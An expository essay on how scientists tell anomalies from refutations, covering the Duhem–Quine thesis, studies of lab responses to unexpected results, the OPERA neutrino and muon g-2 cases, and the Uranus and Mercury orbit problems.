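# Anomaly or refutation: how scientists treat results that conflict with their hypotheses

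## Why a failed prediction does not say what is wrong

In the philosophy of science, an *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with what a theory and its side assumptions predict, while scientists still keep the theory. A *refutation* is a result, or a set of results, that scientists take as sufficient reason to reject the theory itself. An anomaly can later be treated as a refutation. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law of gravity, but they came to count the misfit against the law only after Einstein offered a replacement in 1915. Much of the debate about what separates anomalies from refutations starts from a point of logic called the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The thesis is roughly that a failed prediction shows that the theory or one of its side assumptions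 is wrong, but not which.

johnswentworth (2024), a writer on the online forum LessWrong, made up a small example in *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*. Some physics students learn Newtonian mechanics and calculate that a certain pendulum will take about 3.6 seconds to swing out and back. They set it up, pull it to one side and let go. The stand tips over and everything lands on the floor. Stopwatch in hand, they time how often the motionless pendulum returns to the same position, record a period of 0.0 seconds, and announce strong evidence against Newton. The professor protests that nobody had allowed for the stand tipping, and that the same mechanics, applied to the shape of the stand, would have predicted the fall. The students reply that this is hindsight. If the professor may revise the prediction after seeing the result, how could anyone ever show the theory to be false?

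The students are wrong about Newton, but their last question is fair, and answering it requires looking at where the 3.6 seconds came from. Newton's second law, applied to a weight on a string, gives the period as P = 2π√(L/g), where L is the string's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, a period of 3.6 seconds fits a string about 3.2 metres long. But the formula holds only if the point of suspension stays still, the swing is small, the string neither stretches nor weighs much, and air resistance is negligible. The students also need the right value of g for their location, a correct measurement of the string and a stopwatch that keeps time. Each of these seven is an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an additional assumption about instruments, conditions or other causes that one needs to derive a prediction from a theory. The stand fell over, so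 the first assumption was false. In part two of *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, the professor gives much the same reply, that the students used many laws, assumptions and approximations, as well as some mathematics, so the failed prediction did not come from Newtonian mechanics alone.

The students' figure of 0.0 seconds is also not a measurement of a period, because a pendulum has to leave a position before it can return to it, as one reader of the parable pointed out. The figure is an *artifact*, a result that comes from a fault in the measurement, the calculation or the test rather than from the thing under study.

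### The logic of a failed prediction

Gillies (1995) describes two patterns of argument from a failed prediction in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*. In the simple one, a hypothesis h implies an observation O, O does not occur, and so h is false. This inference, called *modus tollens*, is valid. Gillies's example is Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If astronomers plot many positions of a planet and the points do not lie on such an ellipse, the law is false.

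Newton's theory does not work like this. Gillies notes that even his three laws of motion and the law of gravity together imply nothing observable about the solar system until someone adds auxiliaries, for instance that no other forces act on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them. With T for the theory and A1 to An for the auxiliaries, the pattern becomes:

- If T, A1, A2, … and An are all true, then O.
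- O does not occur.
- So T, A1, A2, … and An are not all true.

This argument is as valid as the simple pattern, but its conclusion is much weaker. It shows that at least one statement in the group is false, but not which one. In the pendulum case the group has eight members, Newton's laws and the seven auxiliaries. Eight statements can be true or false in 256 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all eight are true. Newton's laws are true in 127 of the remaining 255. These counts are not odds, since a wobbly stand is far more likely to be at fault than a law of motion, but they give a sense of how little logic alone can rule out.

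Even the Kepler case relies on optics, because astronomers get planetary positions from telescopes and correct the readings for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Gillies allows for this by starting from observations that people can provisionally agree on, so the simple pattern holds as long as nobody disputes the data.

### Duhem's argument

Duhem published his version in 1906 and confined it to physics. His chapter *Physical Theory and Experiment*, in the book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, begins with a physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry movement and the back roots carry sensation. The physiologist cuts a front root and checks whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. Duhem grants that the physiologist can, with discipline, put the theory out of mind while looking, but a physicist cannot, because adjusting an instrument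 or interpreting a reading requires theory.

Duhem's first worked case concerns polarized light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. F. E. Neumann held that this direction is parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should combine with the incoming beam to give alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no such bands and declared Neumann wrong. Duhem points out that Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that light consists of simple vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their mean kinetic energy measures the brightness, and that the darkening of a photographic plate tracks that brightness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had shown that the assumption about energy could be at fault. If brightness is measured by mean potential energy instead,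 Neumann's proposition is compatible with the absence of bands.

The second, more famous case concerned the theory, held by Newton and his followers, that light is a stream of tiny projectiles. Their account of refraction implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the rival wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light was slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought this settled the question. Duhem raised two objections. First, Foucault's result counted against Newton's whole system of optics, including its assumptions about how water and glass attract and repel the projectiles, and Duhem thought that physicists who cared to could have built a projectile theory that agreed with the result. Second, even refuting every projectile theory would not prove that light consists of waves in an ether, since nobody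 can be sure of having listed every possible hypothesis. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed another, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the location of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

Duhem considers a falling weight whose acceleration, measured with a sensitive apparatus, is not quite uniform. A physicist can rebuild mechanics, or can attribute the deviation to air resistance and correct for it. Duhem accepts that physicists will choose the correction and are right to, because rebuilding mechanics would destroy a system that represents a vast number of experimental laws, while corrections of this kind have often worked before. But he insists that the choice is not logically required and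 that it can be wrong. For example, physicists long attributed the diffraction effects that Grimaldi had observed to some cause of error before they gave up the principle that light travels in straight lines.

Duhem calls what guides such choices "good sense". He describes how Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory with one correction after another while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. Biot stopped after Foucault's measurement. Duhem writes that Biot could have continued without contradicting himself, but that it would no longer have been sensible.

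Duhem's appeal to good sense is a weak answer without a firmer basis. He partly admits this when he says that good sense does not become clear to everyone at the same time, and that each camp in a long quarrel claims to have it. Gillies accepts the idea but regards it more as a problem for further analysis than as a solution, and his evidence is how badly Duhem himself applied it. Duhem had argued that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet in a wartime booklet of 1915 he dismissed relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

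### Quine's wider claim

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extends the argument far beyond physics. He rejects the idea that each statement, taken alone, has its own range of possible experiences that would count for or against it. He describes all of a person's beliefs, from local geography to logic, as one connected fabric that meets experience only along the edges. When an observation conflicts with these beliefs, some of them have to change, but people have a lot of freedom in choosing which. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he writes, if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere, such as pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or false.

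A student who wanted to keep the 3.6 seconds could therefore claim that the whole class had imagined the fall. Quine does not recommend this, and he observes that people tend to disturb their system of beliefs as little as possible. An unexpected experience on Elm Street may lead someone to change a belief about whether there are brick houses there, but hardly ever a belief about physics. The wish for simplicity also guides such choices. But Quine gives these factors only a couple of sentences, mostly to describe what people tend to do, and he offers no procedure for finding the error.

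Duhem and Quine disagreed, although the Duhem–Quine thesis is named after both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* splits the thesis into two claims: that observations cannot count against single statements, because statements are interconnected, and that anyone who wants to keep a particular statement can always adjust another. Duhem held a version of the first claim, for physics, but never held the second. In his account, a physicist who tries to save a hypothesis by changing something else has no guarantee of success. He also did not want the argument extended to other fields, and he declined to follow the thinkers who had applied it to history and theology by 1913.

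They also differ over how much a failed prediction calls into question. For Quine it is the whole of science. Gillies objects that the astronomers who predicted Neptune from the motion of Uranus used a large group of hypotheses, but not the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. He does agree with Quine that mathematics and logic can be revised, since Einstein revised the geometry that physicists use. Gillies seems right about the size of the group, and this matters in practice because scientists can work through a few dozen assumptions after a failed experiment, many of them easy to check, but not the whole of human knowledge.

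### Testing the assumptions separately

Some of the logically open choices are more reasonable than others. Duhem showed that a single failed prediction does not locate the fault, but scientists are rarely limited to a single result. Several readers of the pendulum parable suggested holding the stand firmly and repeating the experiment. The students can also compare the stopwatch with another clock and measure the string again. Duhem's argument applies to each of these checks too, because each has its own auxiliaries, but the auxiliaries are mostly different. Comparing two clocks, for example, does not depend on the stand or on the formula for the period. All the checks would mislead the students in the same direction only if several unrelated errors happened together. The checks do not prove where the fault lies, but their results are usually good enough to act on.

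Reynolds (2018), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, describes how Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel suggested in the 1820s that Uranus might move oddly because the pull of gravity on a body depends on its chemical composition. Bessel tested this idea on Earth by timing pendulums made of different materials. He found no effect, and the proposal was dropped. Even Karl Popper, the philosopher who made openness to refutation the mark of science, agreed that physicists have to guess which part of a system is at fault, "perhaps helped by independent tests" of some of its parts.

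Separate testing also answers the students, because it could show that the professor's explanation is false. If the explanation is right, the period should be close to 3.6 seconds once the stand is clamped. If the stand holds and the period is two seconds, the professor is wrong about what went wrong. The assumption was also made before the experiment, since, as another reader noted, the classroom diagram already showed a fixed point of suspension. Some philosophers use probabilities to work out how far confidence in each assumption should fall after a failure, but scientists can decide what to test first without settling that question.

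### Where the fault can lie

There are five main places to look for the fault. It makes sense to check them roughly in order of effort, since a second reading of the stopwatch takes a minute and a new mechanics would require changes throughout physics.

The measurement may be wrong, in which case O did occur and the second line of the argument is false. An error of this kind is likely if the discrepancy disappears when someone else repeats the observation, or when the instrument is replaced, for example with a different stopwatch.

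The calculation may also be wrong. In that case, every assumption in the group may be true and the observation accurate, but O never followed from the group. A second person can find this out without a new experiment, by deriving the prediction independently or writing a simulation from the same laws and getting a different number. One reader proposed a simulator that uses only Newton's principles and reproduces both outcomes, the swinging pendulum when the stand holds and the fall when it does not.

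If both hold up, the next step is to check the conditions of the test, meaning the known assumptions that may not have held during it. Inspection may be enough, as when the stand is lying on the floor. Otherwise, the evidence that a failed assumption caused the discrepancy is that the discrepancy shrinks when someone restores the assumed condition and grows when they depart further from it. The size of the discrepancy also helps identify the cause. An error of ten centimetres in the length of a 3.2-metre string changes the period by only about 0.06 seconds, so it cannot explain a large miss. A swing of 60 degrees to either side, far too wide for the simple formula, would lengthen the period to about 3.9 seconds.

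An unknown cause is harder to identify because no one knows to check for it. A discrepancy suggests such a cause when it persists through the earlier checks and has a regular pattern. Someone can then use the pattern to work out what the cause would have to be and find it by other means. The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of this method succeeding.

Evidence against the theory itself grows when the same discrepancy appears in many systems that involve different auxiliary assumptions, when searches for an unknown cause find nothing, and when another theory gives the right value. The new theory must also preserve what the old one got right, which Reynolds calls the tricky part of changing an established hypothesis.

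These last two can be very hard to tell apart. Reynolds's main example is the rotation of spiral galaxies. If a galaxy's mass is distributed roughly as its light is, Newton's laws imply that orbital speed should fall with distance in the outer regions, as it does for the planets around the Sun. Vera Rubin and her colleagues measured 21 spiral galaxies and did not find the expected long decline in any of them. Speeds stayed roughly level as far out as they could measure. An error in one observation could not plausibly explain a result found in so many galaxies. One response is to infer a large amount of unseen matter. Another is to change the law of gravity, for example by adding a term that weakens with distance more slowly than the inverse square. Such a term would give level speeds far out and barely change the planets' orbits. Reynolds cites objections that defeat this simple version,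 but other modifications have defenders. The measured speeds alone are not enough to decide between unseen matter and a different law.

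## How scientists respond to unexpected results in practice

Most unexpected results turn up during routine work, and the scientists who see them suspect a problem with the experiment. Few results force a choice between unseen matter and a new law of gravity. Psychologists have studied how scientists respond to unexpected results by collecting cases from the history of science and observing laboratory meetings.

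### Seven responses, and an eighth

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) sorted people's responses to anomalous data into seven kinds. They were writing about science teaching, because pupils often keep an old belief after a demonstration meant to refute it, but they found the same responses in the history of science. The kinds differ in whether a person accepts the data as valid, can explain them, and changes their theory.

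| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains the data? | Changes the theory? | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Palaeontologists discussed mass extinctions at a conference without mentioning Luis Alvarez's iridium |
| Reject | No | Gives a reason for rejecting them | No | Most astronomers at first blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it |
| Exclude | Undecided | No | No | Researchers could treat Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, as another field's problem |
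| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Astronomers expected to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory eventually |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Some scientists argued that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above |
| Change the periphery | Yes | Yes | Only less central assumptions | An opponent of Galileo placed the Moon's mountains inside a smooth, transparent crystal sphere |
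| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, for Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

Alvarez's result appears twice in the table. In 1980 he and his colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out, and argued that a meteor or comet had brought it. Some scientists ignored the finding, while others accepted the measurement and looked for a source on Earth.

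Chinn and Brewer give similar examples from classrooms. Many students believe that a light bulb uses up some of the electric current. When a teacher put a current meter on each side of the bulb and both showed the same reading, some students said the apparatus was broken. In Chinn and Brewer's own experiments, undergraduates read about a theory and then about data that conflicted with what they believed. One student put off judging the evidence for quantum mechanics, answering "I'll tell you in 20 years". Another, who thought a meteor had killed the dinosaurs, read data designed to contradict this theory, wrote that the data further proved it, and reported believing it more strongly than before.

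Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested the classification in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and found that it mostly held up. They added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. This was a sensible addition, since uncertainty is often the most accurate response just after a surprise. According to Research Outreach, a later synthesis by Potvin arrived at eleven responses.

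To find out how scientists usually respond to unexpected results, researchers have to record ordinary results as they come in, including the many that nobody publishes. Chinn and Brewer's list of possible responses does not show how common each one is, because they chose their historical examples to illustrate the categories, and historians mostly write about surprises that turned out to matter.

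### What happens in laboratory meetings

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading biology laboratories at an American university, as he describes in *How scientists think*. He recorded their weekly meetings, interviewed the presenting scientists before and after, and read their grant proposals and drafts. He relied mainly on the meetings because the scientists often could not remember later how an idea had developed.

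Dunbar later worked with Fugelsang, Stein and Green on *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), which analysed twelve meetings from three molecular biology laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments and 417 results, and 223 of the results (53%) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions. For 196 of these (88%), the scientists' first explanation was a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. For the other 27, they first applied an existing theoretical model or revised one.

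The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 inconsistent results with further experiments, some with the same method and some with a modified one. The unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. They then gave theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 (61%) and still blamed the method for 33.

These figures imply that the scientists moved from blaming the method to revising their theory in at least 24 cases, because at most 27 of the 51 results that ended with a theoretical explanation could have started with one. Of the 154 surprising results they pursued, 70 did not recur and another 33 recurred but still looked like faults, so about two thirds gave them no reason to change a theory. The figures don't show which explanations were correct, because the study recorded what the scientists thought at the time and did not check it against later knowledge.

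Dunbar told Times Higher Education that scientists look for new hypotheses once a pattern of unexpected results develops, and that the whole group then gets involved. Their comparisons also change. Mixing Memory's *Self-Perpetuating Paradigms* (2005), a post on a cognitive psychology blog, quotes Dunbar's finding that after one odd result a scientist tends to recall a similar experiment, often on the same organism. For example, a colleague might say that a strange band on a gel also appeared in their experiment and turned out to be degraded material. After a series of odd results, scientists start to compare their findings with mechanisms in other organisms.

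How scientists respond also depends on when the unexpected result occurs and which assumption it conflicts with. Dunbar found that scientists ignored an unexpected result early in a project if it conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis they had adopted to get the experiment to work. They paid attention to an early result that conflicted with a central assumption of the field, and to any unexpected result late in a project.

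Dunbar's earlier analysis with his student Lisa Baker seems to conflict with the figure of 88%. They examined four meetings of one laboratory, with 22 expected and 18 unexpected findings, and reported little attempt to explain the unexpected ones away. Eight of the ten findings that went against the scientists' hypotheses led to new hypotheses. The later study covered far more results, so its figures are a better guide to what scientists usually do. But the earlier analysis also found that the group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected findings and only 23 about the expected ones. This is compatible with the later study, because scientists who blame the method may still spend a long time on the result.

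Fugelsang and colleagues tried to reproduce the pattern with 32 paid participants, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The participants first read a plausible account of how the pill might work, an implausible account, or a statement that its ingredients were unknown. They then saw 40 patients one at a time. Happiness was more common with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong version of the data and 30 in the weak version. At first, the difference between strong and weak data affected ratings less when the theory was implausible, but after all 40 patients this gap was no longer statistically significant. Participants who expected an effect quickly accepted that there was little sign of one, whereas those who expected none needed to see more patients before they accepted a strong effect.

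### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Repetition helped persuade the biologists to take a surprising result seriously. In 2011, however, a group of physicists obtained the same surprising but incorrect result twice.

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported, based on some 16,000 detections, that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic uncertainty, from possible faults in equipment and calibration, was estimated at 7.4 nanoseconds. The gap was about six times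 the combined uncertainty, far too large to be chance.

The team reported a timing discrepancy that they could not explain after months of checks, but they did not claim to have overturned relativity. They deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation and said they would keep looking for unknown systematic errors. There was already some evidence against a real effect. If neutrinos were always this much faster than light, those from a stellar explosion seen in 1987, roughly 168,000 light years away, would have arrived about four years before its light, but they arrived only a few hours before it. Those neutrinos had much lower energies, however, so the comparison did not settle the question.

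One possible source of error was the method of matching arrivals to departures. CERN had been sending neutrinos in pulses about 10 microseconds long, more than a hundred times the size of the effect, so the team had to compare the shape of the whole pulse with the pattern of arrivals. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, which gave each neutrino a clear departure time. OPERA recorded 20 of these neutrinos, which arrived 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the pulse shape as the cause, but the test used the same cables and clocks, so it could not rule out a fault in them.

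In early 2012 the team found two faults in that equipment. A loose optical fibre connection was delaying the time signal from the GPS receiver, which made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds too early. A clock was also running slightly fast, which made them seem about 15 nanoseconds too late. Together they account for 58 of the 60 nanoseconds. Data from a neighbouring detector, LVD, supported this explanation. The recorded times of cosmic-ray particles that passed through both detectors showed that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds relative to LVD's between 2008 and 2011. After correcting for both faults, the team found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, a difference smaller than the measurement's uncertainty.

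Other experiments tested the result independently. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing equipment, had recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found no significant difference from the speed of light. In May 2012 CERN sent another set of short pulses, and Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA all measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light.

The OPERA case shows a weakness in treating a repeated result as a reason to look for a theoretical explanation. Repeating a measurement with the same equipment makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does little to rule out a loose cable, which will affect every run. A repeat is much more informative if it changes the part that someone suspects. The biologists' follow-ups included both kinds of repeat, and the published counts do not separate them.

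### The muon's magnetism

In other cases the error is in the prediction rather than the measurement. Iorio (2014), in *Gravitational Anomalies in the Solar System?*, recalls rumours in the late 1980s that Uranus was straying from its calculated path by a fraction of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Known sources of observational error were about as large as the deviations, yet some researchers used the deviations to predict the position of an unseen planet. The calculations turned out to have used an inaccurate mass for Neptune.

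The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a harder case because the calculation was the best that specialists had. A muon acts like a tiny magnet. Its strength depends on a number called g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon did not interact with the short-lived particles that constantly appear and disappear around it. These interactions raise g by about 0.1%. Physicists express this excess as a = (g − 2)/2 and measure it by sending muons around a magnetic ring and timing how fast their magnetic direction turns. They call a the "anomalous" magnetic moment, but the word here means only the departure from 2, which theory predicts. The measured value of a did not match the predicted value.

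| | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Measurements combined, 2021 | 116,592,061 | 41 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurements combined, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had found a gap between the measured and predicted values in the early 2000s. In 2021 a new experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, confirmed Brookhaven's value, and the combined measurement was 251 units above the prediction, or 4.2 times the combined uncertainty. Many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible. Fermilab published its final result in June 2025, a = 0.001165920705 with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. By then the gap between the combined measurement and the latest prediction was about 38 units, well within the uncertainty. Since 2021 the measured value had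 moved by about 10 units and the prediction by 223. The final measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by nearly six times the uncertainty.

Almost all of the change came from one part of the calculation, the effect of short-lived particles made of quarks. The equations for these are too hard to solve directly, so physicists estimate the effect in two main ways. In the data-driven method, they measure how often collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, produce such particles, and convert the rates into a contribution to a. In the lattice method, they use supercomputers to simulate the force between quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, the international group that compiles the prediction, used the data-driven value in 2020. In 2021 a team known as BMW published a lattice value that was much closer to the measurement. In 2023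 CMD-3, a collision experiment in Novosibirsk, reported higher rates than earlier experiments, which would also shrink the gap. The Theory Initiative could no longer combine the collision data into one reliable value, so in 2025 it used lattice results for this contribution.

Nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree. If the older ones are right, the lattice calculations must contain an error, and the gap between prediction and measurement could return. Several lattice groups have obtained similar values for important parts of the calculation, so a simple mistake by one group is unlikely, but they could still share an error. MUonE, a project at CERN, aims to determine the same contribution by scattering muons off electrons. For now the prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so their agreement does not rule out a smaller effect from unknown particles.

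### Is it bias to blame the method first?

Blaming the method first is reasonable if most unexpected results are errors. The biologists Dunbar interviewed gave this as their reason, and the follow-up counts broadly support them. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's impression, not based on a count, that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. Fugelsang and colleagues also argue that someone who revised a theory after every surprise would never hold one long enough to learn much from it.

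An error rate can justify doubting an unexpected result, but only until someone checks the result. The biologists did not follow up 69 of their 223 inconsistent results, and if any of these were discoveries, they went unnoticed. Mixing Memory quotes a biologist who had worked with fruit flies and worried constantly about stray insects getting into the bottles. If red-eyed flies appeared in a bottle of white-eyed mutants, the usual response was to assume contamination and throw out the red-eyed flies, or more likely the whole stock. Contamination is usually the right diagnosis, but throwing out the flies destroys the evidence that could show it to be wrong.

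The blog post also argues that such diagnoses reinforce themselves. Scientists explain a new surprise by analogy with an old one, so if they blamed contamination before, they will tend to blame it again. Dunbar's counts fit part of this account. When scientists compared a problem with a specific earlier case in the same organism, 22 of the 31 cases came from their own laboratory. If nobody properly tested the first diagnosis, later ones based on it are no better supported, however many there are.

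When scientists blame the method for an unexpected result, it helps if they name a specific fault, such as a wrong incubation temperature or a loose cable, because colleagues can't check a vague claim that something went wrong. Chinn and Brewer describe a study by Pickering and Monts of undergraduates whose chemistry results contradicted what they believed. The results were correct, but 45% of the students said they were wrong, and nearly half of those students gave only a vague reason or none.

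The more serious problem is that scientists tend to check welcome results less carefully. In the recorded meetings, a result that matched the prediction usually led straight to the next planned experiment, and Fugelsang and colleagues conclude that such data meet "little scrutiny". Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments, 20 of them have a fault, and in 5 of those 20 the fault pushes the result towards the expected value. If the scientists carefully check only the results that disagree with their theory, they may find the other 15 faults, but these 5 will remain and bias the evidence in the theory's favour, even though each check was sound.

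Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements rose gradually instead of moving straight to the right value, because physicists looked hard for errors when their number was far above Millikan's and less hard when it was close. Theorists can be selective too. Einstein, for instance, did not publish an early calculation of Mercury's orbit that came out wrong.

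Colleagues offer some protection against a scientist's bias toward a favoured hypothesis, since they may have less invested in the result. But a whole group can share that bias. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, cite cold fusion, where large groups of scientists kept their favoured hypothesis although more standard explanations of their data were available.

A more direct remedy is to do the checking before anyone knows whether the result is welcome. At Fermilab, two people outside the muon collaboration set the experiment's main clock to a frequency they kept secret. The analysts could look for faults and settle their methods, but they could not calculate the true value of a until the frequency was revealed, so they could not stop checking just because the answer looked right. OPERA's team had also worked blind, using outdated timing corrections until the analysis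 was finished, which kept their expectations out of the analysis but could not reveal a loose fibre.

Scientists can use controls to detect equipment faults. Dunbar and Klahr report that experienced scientists build many control conditions into an experiment so that they can trace unexpected results to their source. Some of these controls are samples whose correct result is already known. If one gives the wrong result, the scientists know that the method has a problem, even when the main result is what they had hoped for.

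## Mercury's orbit before Einstein

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury did not keep to the paths they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. In both cases, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unseen planet was pulling the known one off course. His reasoning was much the same each time, but he was right only about Uranus.

### Uranus and Neptune

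William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but other astronomers had already recorded it 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. These old positions should have helped to establish the planet's orbit, but *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how no single orbit fitted both the old and the new observations. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observers. Soon after he published his tables, however, Uranus began to depart from the tables too. The error was about half an arcminute by 1832, according to *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (2024), and in 1837 George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, pointed out that it was growing fast.

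Several explanations for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions failed because they implied the wrong pattern of errors. A comet striking Uranus around 1781 would have changed its orbit once, but the errors kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a thin medium that slowed the planet fit the observations, which spanned more than a century. By the 1840s astronomers had also abandoned Bessel's idea about chemical composition, as Lahav and Massimi (2014) report in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*. Two possibilities remained. Newton's law might not hold exactly so far from the Sun, or there might be another planet.

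In 1845, Le Verrier began by recalculating the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and found that earlier astronomers had left out some effects. Including them reduced the errors, but they were still larger than any plausible mistake in the observations. He then reworked the old observations and chose 262 newer ones to set beside them. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes his view that astronomers should change the law of gravity only after examining every other cause and finding it inadequate. He argued that people had blamed the law before, and closer study of the facts had always proved them wrong.

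Le Verrier assumed that the unseen planet lay about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, in the plane of the Earth's orbit, and calculated where it had to be to produce the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. In June 1846 he gave a position that he thought might be off by 10 degrees. By the end of August he had a full orbit, a mass of 1/9300 of the Sun's, and an apparent width of 3.3 arcseconds, large enough for a good telescope to show a disc instead of a point. His letter to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory arrived on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a younger assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. They soon found one that was not on the chart, within a degree of the predicted position, and by the next night it had moved as a planet would.

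John Couch Adams, a young mathematician at Cambridge, had made similar calculations, and James Challis had been searching from the Cambridge Observatory since July. Challis recorded the planet three times without recognising it. Adams published nothing about his prediction until after the discovery, and Krajnović reports that Adams's predicted positions for the planet were spread over more than 20 degrees, so the credit belongs to Le Verrier.

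The false auxiliary hypothesis was that astronomers already knew of every body large enough to disturb Uranus. Lahav and Massimi note that Karl Popper described the new planet as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. It did shelter the theory, but Le Verrier also risked being wrong, because anyone with a good telescope could look where he said and find nothing. The observation in Berlin did not depend on the motion of Uranus. If he had said only that something invisible was disturbing Uranus, he would have made what philosophers call an *ad hoc change*, one that a scientist makes only to absorb a conflicting result and that adds no new testable prediction.

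Le Verrier had put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, but the true figure is about 30. He had also estimated its mass at about twice the true value. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet argued that Galle had found a different planet from the predicted one, and proposed another beyond it. Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between about 1812 and 1842, so he could determine its direction in those years but not its whole orbit. His errors in distance and mass had largely cancelled. His reply seems fair, though it means that the method was better at finding the planet than at describing it. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), Neptune is still the only planet in the solar system discovered from its pull on other bodies.

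### Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds

If Mercury and the Sun were alone, Mercury would follow the same ellipse for ever under Newton's law of gravitation. The perihelion, the point of the orbit closest to the Sun, would stay where it was. But the other planets also pull on Mercury, which makes the whole ellipse turn slowly. Astronomers call this turning the *perihelion advance* and measure it in arcseconds per century.

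Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion moves by about 5,600 arcseconds per century. Berche and Medina (2024) explain in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* that about 5,026 of these come from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point astronomers measure from. The other planets account for about 532 more, which leaves about 43. The table compares the contributions that Le Verrier calculated in 1859, which Ni (2005) lists in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, with the later values that Berche and Medina take from the astronomer G. M. Clemence.

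| Source of the advance | Le Verrier, 1859 (arcseconds per century) | Clemence (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 280.6 | 277.9 |
| Earth | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Mars | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Jupiter | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| Saturn | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Uranus and Neptune | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All planets | 526.7 | 531.5 |
| Left unexplained | 38 | 42.6 |

Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before he turned to Uranus. Observers timed Mercury's transits, its crossings of the face of the Sun, because they give the planet's position very precisely. Le Verrier's first theory of Mercury's motion, from 1843, predicted one stage of the May 1845 transit with an error of 18 seconds, while the standard Berlin tables were wrong by 77. The theory agreed less well with the transit of 1848. Le Verrier then faced the problem that Duhem described half a century later. Ni quotes his remark that astronomers could not yet tell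 whether such a disagreement came from errors in the analysis or from imperfect knowledge of the physics of the heavens.

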